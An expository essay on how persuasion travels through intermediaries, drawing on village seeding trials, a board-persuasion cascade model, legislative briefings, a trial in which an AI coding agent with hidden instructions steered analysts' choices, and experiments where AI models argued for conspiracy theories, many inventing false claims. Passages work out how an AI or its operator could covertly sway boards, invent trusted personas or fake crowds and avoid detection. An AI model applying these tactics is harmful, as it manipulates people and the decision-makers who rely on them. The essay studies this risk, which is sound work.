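Researchers can avoid assuming how opinions spread by running field trials, in which they give information to different kinds of people in different villages and track where it goes. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports two such trials in India. The first covered 213 villages in Karnataka. In each village, the researchers told three or five households that anyone who called a free number would win cash or a phone. They chose these households at random in a third of the villages and picked respected elders in another third. In the rest they chose "gossips," the people villagers named when asked whom to tell so that news of an event or a loan would reach everyone.

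On average, 8.1 households called from each random village, 6.9 from each elders' village and 11.7 from each gossips' village. Chance could explain the difference between the gossip and random villages (p = 0.19), partly because some households chosen at random included gossips. Villages where at least one gossip received the news produced 3.8 more calls than villages where none did, an increase of 65% that chance explains less easily (p = 0.04). The researchers left out one village where a gossip had put up posters and 106 calls came in.

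The elders may have thought a prize draw too trivial to mention. The second trial therefore dealt with childhood vaccination, in 521 villages in districts of Haryana where at most about 40% of children were fully immunized. The researchers recruited up to six ambassadors per village and, for a year, sent them reminders about vaccination camps. In some villages, the ambassadors were randomly chosen heads of household. In each of the others, 17 households named people who were good at spreading news, people whose advice villagers trusted, or people who were both.

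A typical monthly camp vaccinated about 18 children in villages with random ambassadors and 23 in villages with gossips, 27% more (p = 0.05). Trusted people and trusted gossips fell in between, and for most vaccines neither group differed reliably from the random ambassadors or the gossips. Trusted people were less sociable than gossips, with 37% saying they interacted with others very often, compared with 46% of gossips. They were also slightly more likely to refuse the ambassador role.

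So, at least for this message, choosing ambassadors by asking who is trusted worked no better than asking who talks. The ambassadors mainly announced camps and reminded people when shots were due. Trust could matter more when the intermediary has to defend a disputed claim, such as that a vaccine is safe, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test that.

Villagers can name people who are good at spreading news without knowing who is friends with whom. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people notice whose news they keep hearing. They proved that, in a simple model of gossip, counting how often each person comes up as a source eventually ranks everyone correctly by how far their news travels. The villagers' choices may also reflect things a network map leaves out, such as who is charismatic or whom people listen to.

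Kim and colleagues (2015) tested how far social connections alone can guide the choice of whom to reach first. They compared ways of choosing the first people to receive a health program in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 people. In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) cite this trial among those in which targeting opinion leaders did no better than choosing people at random, and sometimes did worse. They developed an explanation using simulations and the trial's data. When most links run through a few popular people, everyone else has fewer links to each other. A villager may then hear about a new practice only from the popular neighbor, which is not enough if the villager has a high adoption threshold.

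A simpler method is to ask a random person to name their friends and then choose one of those friends at random. It works because popular people appear on more lists. In the network of seven above, this method picks Ana 36% of the time, compared with 14% for choosing a person at random. It also spreads the choices around the village, whereas the most popular people tend to cluster together.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes an experiment with 24,702 participants in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach maternal and infant care. The researchers varied the share of households visited from none to all, and chose them either at random or by asking villagers to name their friends. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices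 among everyone, including people who had received no visits.

When the program chose friends, it needed to visit fewer households to reach a given level of uptake across the village. The effects extended to friends of friends, and knowledge spread more readily than practices. This is a relayed effect, although the messages came from health workers and not an AI system. However, only 18 of the 117 outcomes showed a statistically significant effect on people the program had not visited. Much of what people learned apparently did not spread beyond their households, even after nearly two years of monthly lessons.

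Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, that choosing people by their place in the network substantially increased adoption of a health program in urban India. The trials support choosing intermediaries with some care, but they give little support to the obvious choices, the most popular or most respected people.

### What an AI system could find out

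An AI system that knows little about a real network cannot run the greedy algorithm. If it picked people by job title or number of followers, it would repeat the approach that failed with the elders of Karnataka. Most chatbots don't pick anyone. Their users come to them, so in effect they start with a large and fairly haphazard share of the population.

A chatbot with millions of users may not need to reach anyone important to shift public opinion. If Watts and Dodds are right, it could do so by reaching many easily influenced people who know each other. In the trial by Airoldi and Christakis, choosing friends helped most when the program visited a small or medium share of households. The more people a system already talks to, the less it gains from choosing them well. This matters most for influence that nobody planned, since looking for a few powerful intermediaries would not reveal it.

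An AI system that can ask people questions could do much better with a small number of contacts. In Haryana, questioning seventeen households was enough to find useful ambassadors, and none of them had to describe the village's friendships. A personal assistant might learn as much when a user mentions which colleague talked her out of a mortgage. The system would ask whose news gets around if it had an announcement to spread, but to win an argument about the advisory service it would more likely ask whose judgment people trust on farming, since the Decatur leaders had influence only on particular subjects. The villagers were answering human interviewers, however, and people might be warier of a machine that asked whom they trust.

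In a small group with formal roles, the system might not need to ask who passes opinions on, because the group's documents may already show it. For example, the cooperative's board papers have the analyst's name on them.

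## When persuading an intermediary beats addressing the audience directly

Someone who wants the advisory service closed could send an AI's argument through the analyst, or could try to get the directors to talk to the AI themselves. The indirect route is better if it changes opinion more in total, which depends on how many people each route reaches and how far those people move. For a large audience, the average change is a simple product:

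- direct route: share of the audience that talks to the AI × effect on each person who does
- indirect route: share of intermediaries who come to agree and pass the message on × share of their followers who hear it × effect on each follower who does

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town of 10,000 people will vote on a tram line, and the campaign for it has a persuasive chatbot. If 2% of the town talks to the chatbot and their support for the tram rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale, average support across the town rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

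The campaign could instead have the chatbot talk to 50 well-connected residents, each with 200 followers whom none of the others reach. If 30% of these residents pass the message on, half of their followers hear it, and those who hear it move 2 points, the average change among all the followers is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 points. This is a larger average change than the direct route produces, even though each follower who hears the message moves only a fifth as far as someone who talks to the chatbot, because 1,500 people hear the message instead of 200.

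The table shows how far each input would have to change, on its own, for the two routes to tie.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the routes tie |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the town that talks to the chatbot | 2% | 3% |
| Effect on each person who talks to it | 10 points | 15 points |
| Share of intermediaries who pass the message on | 30% | 20% |
| Share of their followers who hear it | 50% | 33% |
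| Effect on each follower who hears it | 2 points | 1.3 points |

Doubling any input doubles the result for its route, so the comparison depends most on the inputs that could be wrong by the largest factor. The most uncertain is the share of people who talk to the AI, which could be under 1% or well over half, depending on whether they already use it. At 30%, the direct route would move the town by 3 points, ten times as much as the indirect route. The next most uncertain is the effect on each follower, which could be close to zero and for which there is little evidence when messages began with an AI.

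### Getting people to talk to the AI

The effect of a conversation is better known. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text chats with British participants. The AI systems moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points out of 100, more than champion debaters or professional canvassers. But the participants had signed up for a paid study, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

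Outside a study, few people take up an invitation to talk to a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat political persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message and then accept it. They placed an ad through Meta, which owns Facebook, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the direct route in the tram example would produce an average change of only 0.09 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

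The conversations cost about five cents each in computing, which removes one traditional reason for using intermediaries. A human canvasser would much rather hold 50 conversations than 200, but for an AI system the difference is a few dollars. The system is limited instead by how many people are willing to listen to it.

This shortage is less severe for a chatbot that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and reaching them takes no advertising. A company could slip its argument into their ordinary chats. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a single open conversation had ten times the effect of covert persuasion.

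An AI's persuasive effect on an intermediary may mostly fade if the intermediary waits months to speak. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This hardly matters for a vote next week, but for one next year the campaign would have to persuade its intermediaries again or approach them closer to the vote.

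### When the intermediary decides for others

Some intermediaries can affect people without persuading them. A minister can sign a regulation, an editor can drop an article, and the maintainer of a software library can accept a change that then reaches every program built on it. In these cases the last two terms of the indirect formula do not apply, and influence depends on the chance of changing the decision and how many people it affects. Pass-through cannot measure this influence, because public opinion may not change.

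Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested how readily such people change policy, using human presenters. They studied the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian towns with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants, and invited a random half to a 45-minute session on research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, but attending raised the chance that a town was sending such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

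About one more town adopted the letter policy for every ten mayors who attended, or for every 26 the researchers invited. Persuading a majority of residents would have taken thousands of conversations in even the smallest town. However, the letters were cheap and easy to introduce, and the mayors heard about them at a convention run by an association they trusted. Persuading a mayor to make a harder decision, such as closing a hospital, would probably take more than 45 minutes.

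People with this much power are also hard to reach. A minister is unlikely to respond to an ad for a chatbot, and an AI system that can outargue a champion debater can't use that skill on someone it can't talk to. The easiest way to reach such a person may be through an adviser, which adds another intermediary.

### Persuading a group through one member

Boards and committees make decisions jointly, and some members may be easier to persuade than others. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyzes how the sponsor of a proposal should approach such a group. Often the sponsor should convince one member whose endorsement then convinces the rest, which the paper calls a persuasion cascade.

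In the model, each member gains G if the proposal is good for them and loses L if it is bad. A member can find out which by studying the sponsor's report, which takes time and effort worth c. Let p be the member's initial estimate of the probability that the proposal is good for them. Approving it without reading the report is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is above L/(G + L). Reading the report and approving only if the proposal is good is worth pG − c, which is positive only if p is above c/G.

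Suppose closing the advisory service needs the approval of two directors, Rosa and Tom. G and L are both 10, and c is 2. Each director will approve the closure without reading the report if p is at least 50%, and will consider reading it if p is at least 20%. Rosa thinks there is a 30% chance that closure would be good for her, and Tom thinks there is an 18% chance that it would be good for him.

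Tom won't read the report because his expected gain from reading it is 1.8 and the effort outweighs that gain, at 2. The sponsor therefore cannot persuade him directly, however strong the evidence. Rosa will read it because her expected gain is 3, and there is a 30% chance that she will then approve the closure. If any closure that is good for Tom is also good for Rosa, her approval raises the probability that this one is good for Tom from 18% to 0.18/0.30, or 60%. He then approves without reading the report. Going through Rosa gives the sponsor a 30% chance of success, compared with no chance if it addresses Tom directly.

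The cascade works only if Rosa's and Tom's interests are close. If what is good for Rosa had nothing to do with what is good for Tom, her approval would leave his estimate at 18%. With these numbers, her approval can lift his estimate to the 50% he needs only if a closure that is good for Tom has at least a five in six chance of also being good for Rosa.

An enthusiast makes a poor first target. If Rosa were 90% sure that closure would be good for her, reading the report would lower her payoff by 2 and spare her an expected loss of only 1. She would approve it unread, and Tom would learn nothing from her approval. Caillaud and Tirole conclude that the sponsor should look for the member whose interests are closest to the sponsor's but who can still sway the others. They call this person the informational pivot.

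Suppose the board adds a third director, Maya, who is 60% sure that closure would be good for her. Suppose also that any closure good for Rosa is good for Maya. Maya is the sponsor's closest ally, but even if she read the report and approved it, Tom's estimate would rise only to 0.18/0.60, or 30%. The sponsor would still do better to convince Rosa, even though she initially opposes the plan.

The sponsor can sometimes do even better by leaving members unsure who has read the report. Two directors may each approve because they think the other has probably checked it, even though the sponsor asked neither to do so. This fails if the directors tell each other before the vote whether they have checked it. An AI system that advised every director privately could create the same uncertainty without anyone intending it.

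The model is not about AI, and its sponsor cannot lie. The report contains real evidence, and a member who reads it learns the truth about their own interests. Tom's reasoning is therefore sound, though there is still a 40% chance that closure will hurt him. If an AI could mislead Rosa, her approval would be weaker evidence than Tom thinks.

### Evidence from a legislature

The political scientist Adam Zelizer found something like a persuasion cascade among state legislators, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). While working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern US state, he briefed about 75 legislators on randomly chosen bills, mostly about veterans. Each legislator got a one-page report on each of four bills and about 15 minutes of discussion. It took about 20 briefings to win one public supporter for a bill.

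Most of these legislators shared an office suite with one or two others, so Zelizer could check whether briefing one legislator changed an officemate's position. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, put the effect on officemates at 80% of the effect on the legislators he briefed. In the later interview he put it at about 60%. In the tram example, if the intermediaries also move 10 points, the indirect route needs a pass-through of only 13% among the followers who hear the message, far below either figure.

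The conditions were close to ideal for persuasion through an intermediary. Legislators chose their own officemates, who tended to be friends from the same party with similar districts, so their interests were closely aligned, as Caillaud and Tirole's model requires. The bills were also popular and obscure. Zelizer expects a much smaller effect on contested issues, where legislators know more and have firmer views.

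Christian Fong found a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who usually backed that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They seem to have followed someone who shared their outlook and had just learned more about those subjects than they had.

### What the indirect route costs

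An intermediary can refuse to take part. Nearly two-thirds of the invited mayors skipped the session in Brazil. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that about a quarter of officials did not change their beliefs when shown research results.

Intermediaries may also care who is asking. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, compared briefings by the legislative group's staff with briefings by an outside advocate. The staff raised support by 16.7 percentage points and the advocate by 1.4. After he adjusted for differences between bills and legislators, the estimates fell to 4.4 and 0.7 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

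Intermediaries who do agree will probably shorten the message. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and moved people 4.2 points less, a loss of roughly 30%. A person repeating the AI's case in conversation faces the same limits and has a worse memory than the AI. They may also mix in their existing beliefs. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), which studies AI agents rather than people, models each agent's opinion as a weighted average of the opinion it receives and the opinion its own evidence supports. If people work similarly, a well-informed intermediary will pull the message back toward their own view.

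Intermediaries ask for reasons more persistently than their audiences do. An analyst who has to defend a recommendation to the board will want to know how the AI reached it. An intermediary's followers may settle for less. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had US state legislators write to voters about issues on which they disagreed. The letters moved voters toward the legislator's position whether the explanation was brief or detailed. An AI system may therefore need a strong case to persuade a legislator, who can then persuade voters with little explanation.

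The most serious risk is that an intermediary reveals the attempt. If an ordinary user of the tram chatbot decides that it is manipulative, the campaign loses one vote. But suppose that 5 of the 50 well-connected residents tell their followers that the campaign tried to use them, half of those followers hear it, and each moves 6 points against the tram. The campaign then loses 5 × 100 × 6 = 3,000 points, which cancels the gain from the 15 residents who passed the message on. This risk is greatest for a planned and secret campaign, since there is no plot to reveal if people simply repeat what a chatbot told them.

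### Whether intermediaries act as a filter

All these difficulties are greatest for bad arguments, so trusted intermediaries might protect their audiences from being misled. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the general case for this optimism in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They check whether a message fits what they already know, whether its arguments are good, and whether the speaker is well informed and means well. His argument builds on *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim that people could not safely depend on each other for information without mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed.

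If Mercier is right, the intermediary and the audience should each filter out misleading arguments. Suppose a careful person accepts 80% of sound arguments and 30% of misleading ones. If both people check independently, 64% of the sound arguments get through and only 9% of the misleading ones.

But audiences listen to trusted people partly to avoid checking for themselves. Tom approves the closure without reading the report himself, because Rosa has read it. If the audience relies entirely on the intermediary, 30% of the misleading arguments get through, the same as if the intermediary were deciding alone. A second check also catches few extra errors if both people would miss the same flaws.

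There is some evidence that even the first check is weak when the speaker is an AI. Participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But most participants had little to lose by being wrong, while an analyst who misleads the board could lose their job.

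An intermediary's expertise may not offer much protection against AI persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that knowing a subject protects people less than being willing to think hard about the argument. The AI persuaders' success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much participants enjoy effortful thinking.

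Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. That seems the safer conclusion for intermediaries. An analyst will probably catch an AI that invents crop yields, because the real figures are in the data. The same analyst may accept a one-sided argument for measuring yield per hectare, because nothing in it is false. Intermediaries who screen arguments carefully also make the ones they accept more persuasive. Rosa's approval sways Tom only because she might have said no, so an AI system that gets a slanted argument past her gains more than it would from someone who approves everything.

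### Inventing a trusted person

Instead of persuading a real intermediary, an AI system, or whoever runs it, could invent one who would never refuse, forget the argument or ask for reasons. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest version of this with a chatbot that argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human, and it was equally persuasive in both cases, both immediately and five weeks later.

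Claiming to be human helped with the vaccine skeptics in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, but it gives an AI only the trust that any human stranger would get. A new forum account lacks the analyst's record of reports, which the directors could check against results. Building a reputation for an invented person would take time and much honest, useful work, and identity checks could end the effort at any point.

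Invented people are better than real residents for creating the appearance of a crowd. If people adopt an opinion only after several of their contacts do, ten invented residents may achieve more than one real one, and an AI system can run them cheaply. But acting together makes them easier to detect, because investigators look for coordinated accounts and don't need to judge what any of them posts. A real resident persuaded by the chatbot doesn't show this coordination and can truthfully say they support the tram.

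## How AI advice changes what experts conclude

To work through an intermediary, an AI system first has to change what that person thinks or does. Experts should be hard to influence, because they know the subject and their reputation suffers if they are wrong. The trial built around the farming cooperative tested how far data analysts, one kind of expert, follow an AI agent when more than one answer is defensible.

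### Fifty analysts and a coin

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited people who practice causal inference, which means working out from data what caused what. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a lurid but detailed Chinese account of the trial, reports 61 participants. Fifty used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without AI. All 50 could program in Python or R and had passed a causal inference test, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

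About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined the advisory service voluntarily. The board had set a target of 3 to 4% higher productivity but hadn't specified how to measure it. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach an estimate, and then recommend extending the service, closing it or, as a compromise, running it for a trial year.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who sided with the agent |
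|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to its production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity on farms that joined with the change on farms that didn't. The other method compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts for known differences between the farms.

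For each analyst's agent, a separate coin flip on each choice picked the option the agent would argue for. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point, and make the strongest honest case for it.

The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report that an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points. These figures are consistent. If 72% of choices followed the agent and the other 28% didn't depend on it, half of that 28% would still match the agent's choice by chance, for a total of 72 + 14 = 86%.

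In 38 cases, according to 新智元, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, a difference the researchers put at 53 points. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave it to the agent to carry out. The agent wrote the code and argued for changing two choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

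KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, the tendency for the first proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments toward it. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already chosen a side had their own anchor, and most of them still gave it up when the agent objected.

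That also casts some doubt on KIberblick's advice to write down your preference before prompting the agent. The analyst with the 40-minute plan had done so. The researchers suggest changing the agent instead, so that it gives the best argument for each option or asks for the user's view before offering its own.

Experience, education and low trust in AI did not reliably protect the analysts, 凤凰网 reports. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and beginners. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all the participants were new to the subject. A farm economist with twenty years of experience in crop yields might have been harder to persuade.

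The agent's instructions also required it to take a side, so it may have argued harder than an ordinary agent would. An agent without such instructions still tends to favor certain choices, since 91% of runs ended in the same five. The trial used a single task with synthetic data.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results. Registering late is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a better reason for caution about the trial's borderline results on the final recommendation.

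### From four choices to a recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favor extending the service or closing it. This had a weaker effect. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favored doing so, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with p = 0.069. If the agent's position had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard.

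The recommendation was only partly the analysts' own. By the time they reached it, the board had said how large the estimate needed to be, and the earlier choices had produced it. Each of those choices could move the result by several percentage points.

The choice of weights can determine whether the service passes the board's test. Suppose the service raises output by 1% on a farm that grows 900 tonnes and by 9% on a farm that grows 100 tonnes. If both farms count equally, the average gain is 5%, and the service passes. If each counts in proportion to its production, the gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8%, and the service fails. Both calculations are correct. An agent that wins the argument about weights can therefore influence the decision on closure without arguing about closure itself.

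Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether this had happened in the trial. Knowing only which options the coin had made the agent favor on the four analytical choices, they could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the coin flips removed more than half of the errors. This analysis was exploratory and not among the four effects they had registered. Researchers who look for many patterns after the fact will find some by luck, so the 82% needs confirmation in a new group of analysts. The mechanism is fairly clear, though, because the choices followed the coin closely and moved the estimate substantially.

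The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something that their own estimates did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points (p = 0.110), so the result is inconclusive. If the effect is real, the agent can influence analysts' recommendations even after they have made their estimates.

A director worried about AI influence would probably ask the analyst whether the agent had recommended closing the service. The analyst could truthfully say no. The agent may even have argued for extending the service, after persuading the analyst to use the weights and measures that made it look like a failure.

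### Whose argument it was

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. Of the analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent anywhere. They recalled most of their decisions accurately but usually did not say where their reasons had come from.

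In the survey, 52% of the analysts also rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that the agent's views had been assigned to it. They rated their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four analytical choices averaged 71, and those who had gone against it at least once averaged 73. A board therefore can't tell from an analyst's confidence how much of the analysis the agent settled.

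Some of this may be innocent. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and a good reason for using difference-in-differences is equally good whoever thought of it. Few analysts would name the textbook or colleague they learned it from. An analyst who considered the agent's argument and found it convincing has some right to call the result their own.

But experts also miss influences they have every reason to look for. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years in the business, yet the altered prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, its location and their own expertise. Experience had made the agents better at explaining a valuation,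 but not at recognizing what caused it.

We can't tell from the trial how many analysts were persuaded and how many simply went along, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open. The difference matters because an analyst who has come to believe in yield per hectare will defend it to the board and probably use it again next year, while one who only went along may drop it as soon as a director objects. The two could sound alike at the briefing, since both have the agent's arguments available.

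A board that hears only from the analyst has few ways to find any of this out. The directors know the analyst's record and weigh the recommendation accordingly. But if the trial is a fair guide, the analyst's own judgment decided only about 28% of the choices behind the recommendation. Nothing in the briefing gives the directors a reason to discount the rest for having come from an AI, or to ask how the AI was set up.

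Asking the analyst to show the alternatives would help more than asking them to disclose the use of AI. Turner, who writes about data analysis, wants to be able to explain, before signing a report, why each choice suits the question and how the other options would change the conclusion. In the example of the two farms, a report that gave both the 5% and the 1.8% would show the directors that the conclusion depends on the weights. They could then choose the weights themselves, and who first suggested them would no longer matter much.

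### When following the agent is reasonable

The analysts may have had good reason to defer. In a blind review, 6 of the 11 people who worked without AI had made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

Eleven people is a small group, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Six errors in 11 is compatible with a true error rate of about 23% to 83%, and 3 in 50 with a rate of up to about 17%. The larger problem is that people chose for themselves whether to use the agent. Anthropic also sells the agent, so an outside group should repeat the comparison with random assignment.

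Even if the whole gap is real, it shows that the agent is good at avoiding errors, which is a stronger reason to trust its code than to adopt its preferences. Yield per hectare makes sense for a cooperative short of land, and yield per dollar for one short of cash. Statistical skill can't determine which the cooperative cares about, but the board could have answered that quickly. Yet the analysts followed the agent most often on the choice of measure and weights, which arguably depend most on what the board wants. Only about five more analysts followed it on those choices than on the other two, so the difference may be due to chance.

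The analysts did not know that a coin flip had decided which method the agent argued for. Normally, a capable colleague's preference for a method is some evidence that the method is better, because the colleague has presumably thought about it. In the trial, the agent's preference was not evidence, because it would have argued just as honestly for the other method. Its arguments could still be worth something.

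Research on overreliance usually counts how often people accept wrong AI advice or reject correct advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately used choices with no right answer, so 86% agreement can't count as overreliance in that sense. An analyst choosing between two equally defensible options is no less accurate for taking the agent's. But the board doesn't get the independent judgment it wanted and may have paid for.

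The case for deferring is weaker when some answers are plainly worse than others. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they completed less of the test.

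These results can be consistent with the analyst trial, where people who used the agent made fewer serious errors and expertise gave little protection. The trial compared people with and without an agent, whereas Ma and colleagues compared people who relied on the same agent to different degrees. An agent could improve most people's work and still do harm when they stop checking its output. Expertise can also help people find a mistake in the code without helping them resist a defensible choice, which contains no mistake to find. A reviewer who checks the analyst's report for errors would approve it for the same reason.

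People also can't rely on whether the advice felt useful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment on everyday decisions in which AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options. Most participants still called the advisers helpful after their preferences had moved toward those options. Professionals might notice more in their own field, but the analysts in the trial weren't looking for a hidden preference either.

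### Experts others already rely on

The analysts worked for a fictional client, but experts also use AI on questions whose answers affect other people. AI's effect can depend on which expert is using it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks suspicious areas on the image. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

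Six readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and today's systems are very different. But the finding is a reason not to judge AI advice by its average effect on experts. A tool could help the typical reader and still slightly worsen the advice of the most skilled readers, whom others trust most. Colleagues send these readers the hardest cases, so a second opinion may be less likely to correct their errors.

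Peer reviewers, the scientists who assess manuscripts for journals, are intermediaries much like the cooperative's analyst. An editor relies on their reports to decide what to publish and usually can't repeat their work. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of whom had used AI tools when reviewing. Many researchers use AI to summarize manuscripts, write the reports or identify gaps and missing references.

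Some of these uses leave the judgment to the reviewer, but asking the AI to find gaps may not. Almost every manuscript has gaps, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about which are serious enough to mention, as with the choice of a productivity measure. If the AI points out a small sample and the reviewer agrees that it is a problem, the editor receives a true criticism from a qualified scientist, but doesn't learn that the reviewer, working alone, might have praised the design and worried about something else. However, the survey measured how many reviewers use AI, not how often it changes their verdicts.

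Unlike the analysts, who were using a tool the researchers had given them, reviewers also have a reason to hide their use of AI. Many publishers restrict reviewers from uploading unpublished manuscripts to outside systems, so a reviewer who admits to using a chatbot may be admitting to breaking the rules. The publisher Frontiers has responded by launching its own AI platform for reviewers across all its journals. That removes one reason to hide the use of AI, but an editor would still need to know which criticisms the reviewer had thought of before opening the platform.

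## What persuaded people pass on to others

The cooperative's analyst has to report to the board, but most people who change their minds after talking to an AI system don't have to tell anyone. An AI can therefore change what someone believes without changing what that person tells others. It can also influence what people pass on while their own beliefs stay the same.

### Persuading people who are unsure

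*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a text chat, and they rated their belief again.

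The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The safeguards made little difference, as the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. This was partly because the model failed to make the case for the theory in 15% of the chats where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it.

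Without that instruction, participants were on average about as easy to mislead as to inform, even though a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. They also rated the arguments of the AI that misled them higher in quality.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, tested whether changes in belief carried over into what people would say in public. Each participant talked to one of four leading models of the time, which were allowed to invent evidence. Before and after the chat, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok 4 by 18.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 25.3. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theories.

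| Model | Chats in which it tried to | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share of people ready to post in favor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

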